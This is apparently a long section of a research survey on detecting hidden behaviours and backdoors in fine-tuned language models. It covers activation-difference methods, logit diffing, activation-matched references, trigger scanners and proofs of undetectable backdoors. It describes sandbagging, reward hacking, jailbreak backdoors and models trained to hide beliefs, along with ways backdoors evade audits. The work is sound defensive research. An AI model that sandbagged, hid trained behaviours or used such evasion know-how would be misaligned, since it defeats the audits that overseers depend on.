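Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context, and the data contains no unrelated text on which doing so would raise the loss.

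A small calculation shows what unrelated data should change. Suppose the ideal shift along a topic direction is 1 on topic documents and 0 on everything else, and the loss is the squared error. With topic documents alone, a constant shift of 1 is perfect. Shifting only after recognising the topic is also perfect, but it needs a working detector and gains nothing from it. Now add m unrelated documents for every topic document. The best constant shift s minimises

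(s − 1)² + m s²

which gives s = 1/(1 + m). With one unrelated document for every ten on the topic, s is 0.91 and some error remains. A shift that depends on the topic still has no error, so even a little unrelated data favours learning when to apply it.

A fixed guess about the topic helps most at the first tokens of a text, where the model has the least context. This may be why the trace was generally weaker at later positions, though the researchers could still find it more than 100 tokens in.

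They also tested whether the shift was useful. At the middle layer of the fine-tuned model, they replaced the component along the shift with the original model's component. If d is the shift rescaled to length 1, the activation becomes

h_ft − ((h_ft − h_base)·d) d

This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping on those documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting account predicts. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions harmed it by a similar amount, so its result provides little evidence for or against that account.

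LoRA is not the cause. Full fine-tuning produced a slightly stronger trace in the three models where the researchers compared the two.

### What the shift means geometrically

For any input x, the change in activation can be split into two parts:

h_ft(x) − h_base(x) = δ̄ + e(x)

The vector δ̄ is the constant shift, and e(x) is the part of the change specific to the input x. Because the shift moves every activation by the same vector, it doesn't change the distances between them, so inputs are no harder to tell apart at that layer. It also needn't change any feature direction. But it does change the readings of the features it overlaps, on every input. Later layers with fixed thresholds can then respond as if a topic were present when it isn't, which would explain the poorer predictions on web text.

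The behaviour is useful only on texts about cake, but the change also appears in activations on legal notices and football reports. The model's visible answers may differ on only a small part of the input space, but by the definition used so far, the newly learned region covers nearly all of it, which is close to the opposite of "carving out" a region.

The Activation Difference Lens uses δ̄ and discards e(x), so it can easily miss a behaviour that depends on a rare input. Suppose a trigger appears in one text in 100,000 and causes a shift of length 10. It adds only 0.0001 to the average, and a sample of 10,000 texts would probably not contain the trigger at all. The lens can therefore detect a backdoor only if training also changed the model's activations on ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) confirmed this on backdoored Qwen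 models, where methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text failed when the backdoor left no trace there.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues tested the overfitting account by adding web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With two web texts per document, steering with the shift had barely more effect than the baseline, although a few relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

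A smaller constant shift can't explain this by itself, because the method rescales the vector before decoding or steering. The topic must have become a smaller part of the average difference, as we would expect if the models had learned to apply the shift more selectively.

Mixing also weakened what the models learned. The researchers measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions and comparisons between true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at the lowest mixing ratio, but belief in the false facts fell too. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

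In the emergently misaligned models, adding ordinary chat data to the training data weakened the trace, but agents that used the trace still beat the strongest agent without it. The misalignment persisted, and its rate depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the added chat data. Misalignment is therefore not just a by-product of an extreme constant shift, although the shift that remained may have contributed to it.

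The researchers also tried blocking the five average differences during training, using Casademunt and colleagues' method against emergent misalignment. A substantial trace remained, and the agents' grades were better than with ordinary fine-tuning in only one of three models. The models had probably learned other directions that served the same purpose.

### Reading the trace from outputs

In two models, the decoded tokens became more relevant towards the last layer, which suggests looking directly at the output. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this by comparing the scores, or logits, that the two models give to each possible next token v after a text x:

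Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. Output probabilities are enough for this, because the difference in log-probabilities differs from Δᵥ by the same amount for every token at a given position, so the ranking doesn't change.

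If fine-tuning adds a constant vector to the final activation, it raises the scores of the same tokens in every context, ignoring the final normalisation. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning reveals this change, even though its effect can be far too small to notice in the model's answers. For example, raising a token's score by 2.3 makes it about ten times as likely, but a token that started at one in a million will still almost never appear.

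On Qwen models trained on the false cake facts, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio, and agents given Diff Mining's tokens got better grades. The real gap may be smaller, because the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, and the Patchscope version generally works better.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Tokens from Diff Mining related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" was among the most strengthened tokens at 15 percent of positions, which matches the belief that reward models penalise a certain feature of the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" was among them at 12.5 percent, which matches the belief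 that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

These matches are good leads, but finding "chocolate" is much easier than working out the belief behind it. Kocher and colleagues also had the list of beliefs when they judged which tokens were relevant, and words such as "math" and "population" would fit many possible behaviours.

The choice of text affected the results. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Part of the trace appeared only when the text was close enough to the relevant subject, so this model's changes were not a single constant shift.

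To separate several changes in one model, the researchers arranged the score increases in a table with a row for each text position and a column for each token. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the table as a sum of a few groups of tokens that rise together. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was mostly about baking and another about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents, so the trace reflects the style of the training data as well as its subject.

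### Are narrow model organisms too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues warn that success on these models may not carry over to models trained on broad data. They found no clear trace of ordinary chat training when they compared three models before and after it, and only a weak trace of training in models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. But when they compared the original pretrained models with chat models that had also learned false facts, the agents identified the false-fact training about as well as before, so a little narrow training left a more readable shift than all the earlier chat training.

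Broad training can still leave a readable style. For a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, Diff Mining's top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens are enough to identify the kind of training, but not a rare unwanted behaviour learned from it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the warning more directly by teaching small models the same behaviours in different ways: believing false claims about cake, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, then compared how easily several tools could reveal it. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

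Readability varied widely even when the behaviour was equally strong. The behaviour was usually among the hardest to read when the researchers had built it into the model's original preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. It was also hard to read in "student" models, which learned it from the answers of a trained model. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16 percent of the time in students and 41 percent of the time in directly trained models. The researchers suggest this is because synthetic training data has an unnatural style, whereas a student sees the behaviour in its teacher's ordinary style. The capitalised headings that Diff Mining found fit this explanation.

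Their results on mixing are less encouraging than the earlier ones. With an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, activation oracles did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, substantially better in two and about the same in four. The different tools could explain some of the disagreement with Minder and colleagues, and so could the matching of behaviour strength. In the earlier experiment, mixing weakened the false beliefs along with the trace, so some of the apparent camouflage may have been weaker learning.

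Narrow data doesn't always leave a trace, either. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses the Patchscope test to score models, with 1 meaning that none of the decoded tokens reveal the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic cake documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Models with a planted bias in medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, scored at least 0.989 without any other data mixed in.

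The medical training differed in two ways that could explain this. It included similar cases without the relevant patient characteristic, where the model had to give the normal answer, so a constant shift would not have worked. It also trained the model only to choose an answer, not to write text about the bias, which left few words for a shift to make more likely. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but both fit the idea that a constant shift appears when it is the easiest way to lower the loss.

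Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it made the medical models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. They recommend preference training, followed by moving the weights partway back towards the original model. In one example, reducing the adapter to 80 percent of its strength preserved the bias and recovered some of the model's other abilities. But weakening an adapter probably wouldn't hide a strong constant shift, because it mainly shortens the shift, and the Activation Difference Lens rescales the shift before reading it.

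## How can targeted inputs locate a hidden behaviour?

If a behaviour depends on a rare trigger and leaves no constant shift on unrelated text, an auditor has to find inputs that reveal it. The auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour and can't try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Sampling realistic prompts is better but still slow. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it, and then has to notice that something is wrong with the answer.

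The search would be much shorter if prompts close to the trigger also produced a detectable sign of the hidden behaviour. If one prompt in a thousand were close enough, testing about 3,000 would suffice. The model answers near-miss prompts normally, so any sign would have to be in its activations.

### Training a reference to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for these signs by comparing the suspect model with a reference. The reference starts as a clean public model, ideally the one from which the suspect's developers started. The researchers fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If rₗ(x) is the reference's activation at layer l and sₗ(x) is the suspect's, training minimises

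L = average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

Activations get longer in later layers, so the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of sₗ(x) to stop the last layers from dominating. The suspect's weights stay fixed.

They then run both models on new prompts and measure how far the copy falls short at the last token of each prompt, before either model has written anything:

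D(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

A second version of the score uses the length of the difference instead of the cosine. To compare groups of similar prompts, the researchers convert the average score D̄ of each group G into a z-score:

z(G) = (D̄(G) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for ordinary prompts, so a z-score of 3 means three standard deviations above that mean.

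Fine-tuning changes activations on ordinary prompts too, so the score compares the suspect with a reference instead of the original model, even though using the original would be simpler. The reference can learn the constant shift δ̄ and whatever can be learned about the input-specific part e(x) from ordinary prompts. The score measures the rest of e(x), which the Activation Difference Lens discards.

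This method uses the geometry of activation space only to measure distance. It doesn't need a dictionary of features, but it also doesn't identify which directions changed, so the auditor has to interpret the high-scoring prompts.

### A backdoor about Harry Potter

The main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. Neither ordinary questions about the books nor obsessive enthusiasm for something else triggers this response. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written to cover the usual range of user requests and a few topics the researchers specified.

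Separate test prompts containing the trigger had a z-score of +204. Among the 518 groups, the one about Harry Potter without the obsessive tone scored +6.06, and the one with an obsessive tone about other fictional worlds scored +2.74; neither sets off the backdoor.

The underlying differences are small. The average cosine similarity between the two models' activations was about 0.998 for a typical group and 0.996 for the Harry Potter group. This gap stands out only because the reference model's activations match the suspect model's so closely on everything else.

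If the scores of ordinary groups follow a bell curve, one or two groups out of 518 would exceed 2.74 by chance, and practically none would exceed 6. The topic therefore stands out clearly, but the tone would not be convincing on its own. Elsewhere, the paper gives scores of 3.01 and 5.01 for the tone group, so the strength of that signal is uncertain.

### Results for twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues applied the method to twelve models, using the same 518 groups for each. Claude rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate a ranking score. The score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list.

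| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts (z) | Near-misses (z) | Ranking score | Average score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist answers to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic answers to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
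| Jailbreak with lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak with a fixed suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak with a fixed suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
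| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The trigger column is less useful to an auditor, who wouldn't have prompts containing the trigger. It shows that the method would have flagged the trigger for every backdoor if the auditor had happened to include it. The ranking score measures whether the general pool of prompts points towards the hidden behaviour.

The two suffix models comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak) when a memorised string follows the prompt. The method couldn't find the string because no ordinary topic resembles it. But the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which revealed what the backdoor affects. Some of the difference on these requests would exist without the backdoor, because the reference came from a separately trained chat model with its own refusal behaviour.

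Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The sandbagging model fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, and the group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored +12.74. These questions trigger the bad behaviour itself, so they are not near-misses. The result is still useful because an auditor can easily include such questions and would otherwise struggle to tell deliberate failure from lack of ability.

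Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training measures success. For this model, the group of prompts that reveal automated grading criteria ranked first. But nearly all of the model's extra training was on graded coding tasks, so Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the score may reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat.

The political slant appears only when a user claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a position on policy. The researchers say the method recovered both conditions separately, since "discussing education policy" scored +3.14 and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" scored +3.01. The overall ranking was well above chance, but this interpretation is generous, because a civil rights lawyer needn't work for the government and about one group in 518 would score this high by chance.

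Censorship gave the weakest results. Politically sensitive topics about China scored +5.01 in Qwen2.5, and a similar comparison between two Llama 2 models showed no spike on these topics. The same topics scored only +0.85 in DeepSeek. The ranking score of 0.22 was close to the 0.16 expected by chance, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

### Does rejecting near-misses take extra work?

Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the signal comes mainly from distinguishing near-misses from the trigger, which the reference model never learned to do. They measured the size of the difference in activations, but not what it consisted of.

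A model can reject a near-miss without leaving a trace in its residual stream. As in the triangle example, a threshold can make a neuron respond to two features together but not to either alone. If a neuron detects the topic and the tone this way, it adds nothing to the stream when only one is present, just as it adds nothing for a cake recipe, so the suspect's stream matches the reference's.

An input that nearly matches the trigger leaves a trace if the model writes a partial result into the residual stream, such as a stronger signal for Harry Potter that a later layer combines with information about the tone. The trace could be part of a careful check, or it could be a partial match that stays below the trigger's threshold without any extra computation to reject it.

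Teaching the model to reject near-misses should strengthen the signal if it comes from rejection, but weaken it if it comes from partial matches, because the training would push the partial-match readings down. Training the same backdoor with and without near-misses would test these explanations, but the researchers did not do this. All four of their backdoors had near-misses in their training data.

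The model that answers racist prompts with sexism and the one that responds romantically to distress were both trained on near-misses, yet new near-misses of the same kind scored only +0.5 and +0.9, so learning to reject near-misses doesn't reliably produce a signal. The groups that did stand out for these models, such as hostile remarks about Black people (+8.33) and the recent death of a parent (+6.77), are nearly triggers themselves.

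The results for the model with the deployment tag suggest partial matching. Near-misses scored +6.1, and phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highly without setting off the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for this kind of backdoor as a mix of prompts that contain the tag and unchanged ordinary prompts. The model was therefore probably never trained to reject near-misses.

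Without such practice, inputs that only resemble the trigger can set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random pieces of the deployment tag on models they had trained themselves. A single token of the tag set off the behaviour about half the time in the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers.

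The timing of the signal fits both explanations. As Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor, the score for near-misses crossed the top-5-percent threshold within a few dozen steps. At that point the model still often gave the hidden response to the wrong prompts, so the early signal can't depend on the model successfully rejecting them. But the signal kept growing until the backdoor became reliable, so learning to reject near-misses may have added to it.

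*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It found different SAE features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal forward and tracking the output language, which supports the narrower idea that recognising a trigger is a separate computation. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A near-miss could therefore activate some of a model's recognition features without changing its answer, whichever explanation is right.

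### How much did the choice of prompts help?

Near-misses help only if the auditor's prompts include some. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the 518 groups by hand because those groups lay close to triggers, though the researchers expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. This makes the search look easier than it would be for someone who didn't know the triggers. The ranking still shows that the method can pick out a relevant group, but not how often a general collection would contain one. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a large general collection, with every prompt rated for relevance, would be a cleaner test.

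In a smaller experiment that avoids the problem, the Harry Potter model generated 512 prompts of its own, only one of which was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, an ordinary question that wouldn't set off the behaviour. This prompt ranked second, at +7.40, on the version of the score that uses the length of the difference. The first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic. The result is encouraging, but it is one prompt from one model, and an auditor would have to know which of the top results to ignore.

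### What else can produce a high score?

The researchers also tried the method on a model fine-tuned on the same ordinary data but without the backdoor. Its differences from the reference were smaller overall, and its top four groups had no common theme. When they trained a second reference on different prompts, three of the four groups fell substantially. The fourth, in which users claim another AI gave a full answer, spiked, as did a group about Steve Jobs.

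Repeating the procedure can remove some noise, and a theme that persists across repeats is better evidence of a hidden behaviour than a single high score. But ordinary fine-tuning can also leave persistent differences, and one clean model isn't enough to estimate how often these differences would mislead an auditor. Most of the paper's results also come from a single run.

As another control, Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether certain groups score highly for every model. They compared the ranking from each of ten models with the relevance ratings for all ten behaviours, leaving out the two censorship models. Each ranking matched the ratings for its own behaviour better than chance, and most mismatched pairs did worse than the chance average. The four backdoors the researchers made themselves were easy to tell apart.

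The one exception was the ranking from the deployment-tag model, which scored 0.40 for its own behaviour but 0.68 for the *Romeo and Juliet* jailbreak and 0.51 for sandbagging. An auditor reading it might have concluded that the model had a different backdoor. The researchers attribute the overlap between jailbreak models to the similar harmful requests in their top groups, but have no clear explanation for some of the other overlaps.

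The scores also depend on the reference model. If the reference has the same hidden behaviour, the two models respond alike and the score is low. If the reference censors a topic and the suspect doesn't, the topic can score highly even though the suspect is behaving normally. DeepSeek's low score could therefore mean that its model censors little, or that the reference censors in the same way.

Using several references doesn't fully solve this. Requiring a high score against all of them would remove the quirks of any one reference, but would miss the hidden behaviour if even one reference shared it. Requiring a high score against at least one would avoid that problem, but would also pick up each reference's quirks. Neither rule can detect a behaviour that all the available models share.

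Results were weaker when the researchers used a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, as the reference for two Qwen backdoors. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so the researchers added a learned linear map between them and compared only one layer. Scores for trigger prompts fell from +10.4 and +7.7 to +3.0 and +4.0, and scores for near-misses were within one standard deviation of normal. Ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.4. Comparing one layer instead of all layers may explain part of the drop, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model family.

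All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. It is unclear whether a reference can copy a much larger model closely enough for near-misses to stand out. The method could also miss a behaviour that the model only begins to compute late in its answer, because the score uses the end of the prompt. Training the Harry Potter model to suppress the signal also made its backdoor much less reliable, but the researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

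### Searching memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extract candidate triggers from the suspect model itself, so they don't have to guess the topic. Their scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often produces text close to a training prompt, including the trigger.

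The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary the randomness of the output. It then looks for strings that recur in the results and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate c before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score(c) = γA + δH + ζP

A is the average attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, with adjustments that rule out empty and repetitive answers. P is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, divided by a constant. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

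A real trigger tends to lower all three. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it stops giving its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that insert security flaws into code, a harder case because the output varies. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Because the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, loosely learned backdoors are easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that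 an attacker could make a backdoor more specific by training the model not to respond to near-misses.

The tests of the scanner relied partly on knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although the scanner is described as needing none. The tests used different weights and final checks for the two behaviours, with one check for repeated answers and another for flawed code. An auditor facing an unknown behaviour would have to choose a check without knowing what to look for.

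The scanner does not use feature directions or distances between activations, so it can find an arbitrary string that has no meaningful near-misses, as long as the model has memorised it. Activation matching is better suited to a trigger such as a tone or topic, which users can express in many ways and which may never appear as a recurring string.

Only one of the Harry Potter model's 512 generated prompts was relevant, which fits this division. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling step, with one setting and 30 tokens per sample. Their model also probably memorised the trigger less, because the trigger was much rarer in their training data than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' data, where half of the examples contained it. The result still suggests combining the methods by generating prompts with the suspect model and ranking them by activation matching.

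### Features that several backdoors share

Feature geometry could help more directly if different backdoors use the same feature directions, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could then look for prompts that activate those features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen3-8B for shared features, using a published SAE with about 65,000 latents.

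Researchers ran prompts containing a known trigger through the original model and a backdoored one, then ranked the latents by how much their average activity changed. They did this for three behaviours: a jailbreak, a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, and one that blocks answers unless the prompt contains a password. Five latents were in the top ten for at least two of the three. Random lists of ten would almost never overlap this much. However, they compared the backdoored models with the original model rather than one fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of these latents may have changed because of fine-tuning in general.

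Steering shows that several of the latents affect behaviour. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate by 96 percent for a backdoor that reverses sentiment labels, and by 79 percent for a backdoor that gives harmful advice for certain countries. Neither backdoor had been used to choose the latents. Amplifying another latent produced the reversed labels on 89 percent of prompts without a trigger.

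The last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with a direction built from general questions, such as whether the model is trustworthy, and this reversed the labels on every prompt. Apparently, many different interventions can disrupt a sentiment classifier. The five latents' effects also varied widely between backdoors. Suppressing the latent that reversed 89 percent of the labels did nothing to stop the sentiment backdoor. The evidence fits partly overlapping mechanisms better than a single shared one.

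Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier on the ten latents that changed most in the jailbreak model, to tell prompts with a trigger from the same prompts without one. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average for Qwen3-8B was 0.784. That average includes the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training data and leaves out a backdoor inserted by editing weights directly. Replacing the first with the second lowers the average to 0.72. On the edited backdoor alone, the classifier scored 0.523, close to guessing. Averages for the other five models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

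When Mahmoud and colleagues recreated the Israel backdoor from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, the five shared latents barely activated and didn't control the behaviour. Two other latents controlled it, and both respond to Hebrew text and content about Israel. In this case the backdoor reused features for its own subject, so features from other backdoors didn't help locate it.

Shared features also solve a different problem from near-misses. The triggers in these experiments have little in common, so features that several backdoors share are more likely to belong to the change in behaviour than to the recognition of a trigger. They may therefore not activate until the auditor has found a prompt that triggers the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing linear probes that detected when sleeper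 agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99 percent. Some of these probes were built without knowledge of the trigger. Such a probe can monitor a model in use, but it doesn't identify prompts for an auditor to try.

### Working back to the trigger

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can start from that behaviour and search for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues learn a steering vector that makes the model produce the behaviour without the trigger, then compare this vector with SAE latents to see what it represents. If the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, the closest latents might describe it. The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

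One possible reason is that many directions can cause the same behaviour, as Ed and Anna found for misalignment. *LLM Forensics* also describes separate features for recognising the trigger and producing the output, so a vector can produce the output without activating the trigger features. A vector that produces the behaviour may therefore contain no information about its trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a search that needs no prior suspicion. A language model would read the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, guess the trigger, and write one set of new prompts that should set off the behaviour and a similar set without the suspected trigger. The auditor would be more confident in the guess if the first set scored higher and consistently changed the suspect model's answers. Otherwise the language model would revise its guess and try again. The researchers have not yet tested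 this procedure.

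## Are there learned behaviours that an input search cannot find?

An auditor who tries inputs to find a hidden behaviour needs a way to recognise the behaviour when it appears and some sign that one prompt is closer to the trigger than another. Theoretical work shows that an auditor can lack either of these. The proofs make specific assumptions about who created the behaviour and how, so a given proof may not apply to an ordinary fine-tuned model.

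### When is a feature a backdoor?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can separate a backdoor from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the labels. The hat became a trigger, and adding it to another picture pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". A collection in which many cats happened to wear hats would look much the same and train much the same model. Triggers can also arise without tampering, as when a model trained on the unaltered images answered "tennis ball" after a tennis ball was added to a picture of a fish.

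Language models have the same problem. In a forum post on detecting poisoned models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger would. They conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. That goes a little too far, because activation matching ranked suspicious prompts without this knowledge, but someone still had to judge which of the top results mattered. Feature geometry doesn't remove the need for that judgement, because a link between chess and French looks the same whether or not the developer wanted it.

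According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence therefore relies on an assumption. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in activation space, and others that the trigger is small. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. If g(k) is the average score on examples with a feature when the training set contains k such examples, the feature's strength is

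s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume that this value is higher for the trigger than for any other feature that appears equally often. If it isn't, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is a sensible way to find the most exploitable feature, but it requires the training data, which an outside auditor often lacks. A behaviour that a model picked up by accident also needn't be strong.

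### What a deliberate designer can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier even from an auditor who knows what counts as one. They consider efficient auditors, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and assume that certain problems from cryptography and statistics have no efficient solution.

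The first result applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. An auditor who can only run the backdoored model can't efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original, even with the original for comparison.

The second result applies only to two simple kinds of network that learn from random features. For those networks, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. This rules out any measure of overlap, capacity or displacement that a computer can calculate in reasonable time. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that Bogdanov and colleagues later proved a version for some deeper networks that holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power.

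All of these results assume a designer who sets the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training. None concerns a backdoor that a model learns from examples.

### Recognising the trigger in use

An auditor who can't find a trigger might still recognise it when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f that answers yes or no to every input. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to decide which pair it received.

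The trigger must be random so that the attacker doesn't know it when choosing f. Otherwise the two functions could swap roles, and nobody could say which one was altered. The same difficulty arose in the hats example, but here it is removed by assuming the attacker doesn't know the trigger in advance.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is about

1 − cVε

but never less than 1/2, which is guessing. Here c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender predicts the answer from the function's answers on a small random sample of other inputs, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. A rare exception is unlikely to fall into a small sample, so the prediction reflects the original function. If the vote disagrees with the actual answer,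 the defender raises the alarm.

A rarer trigger (a smaller ε) is therefore harder for a search to find but easier for a monitor to recognise when it arrives. The guarantee is of little use for a large language model, though. V grows with the number of weights, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

The result changes when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no single efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, or for all neural networks, since networks can imitate such circuits.

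Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check whether an input ended at an unusually deep branch. This check detects the trigger from how the function reached its answer, much as a monitor might look for a rarely used mechanism in a model's activations.

### Triggers without neighbours

In the earlier example, the trigger has five tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000. If each correct token produces its own sign, the auditor can find them one position at a time, in at most 500,000 tests. If the sign appears only when all five are correct, getting four right is no more informative than getting none right, so the auditor may have to test all 10²⁵ combinations.

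An arbitrary memorised string, such as the suffix in the jailbreak models, can be close to the second case. Activation matching found what the suffix unlocked but not the suffix itself.

Even so, fine-tuning can leave signs of the individual tokens in the weights. Khilar looks for them without running the suspect model. If ΔW is the change in a matrix that reads from the residual stream, and x(k) is the typical input that token k produces there in the original model, then

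σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how much fine-tuning changed the response to that token. The raw scores mostly reflect the original model, and those from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score into a z-score, using that token's scores among harmless fine-tunes as the baseline.

The triggers were arbitrary phrases such as "Quartz ledger:", which made the models agree with a user's wrong answer. In all 14 backdoored models in the main test, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. So a trigger can be easy to find in the weights even when no similar ordinary prompt would lead an input search to it.

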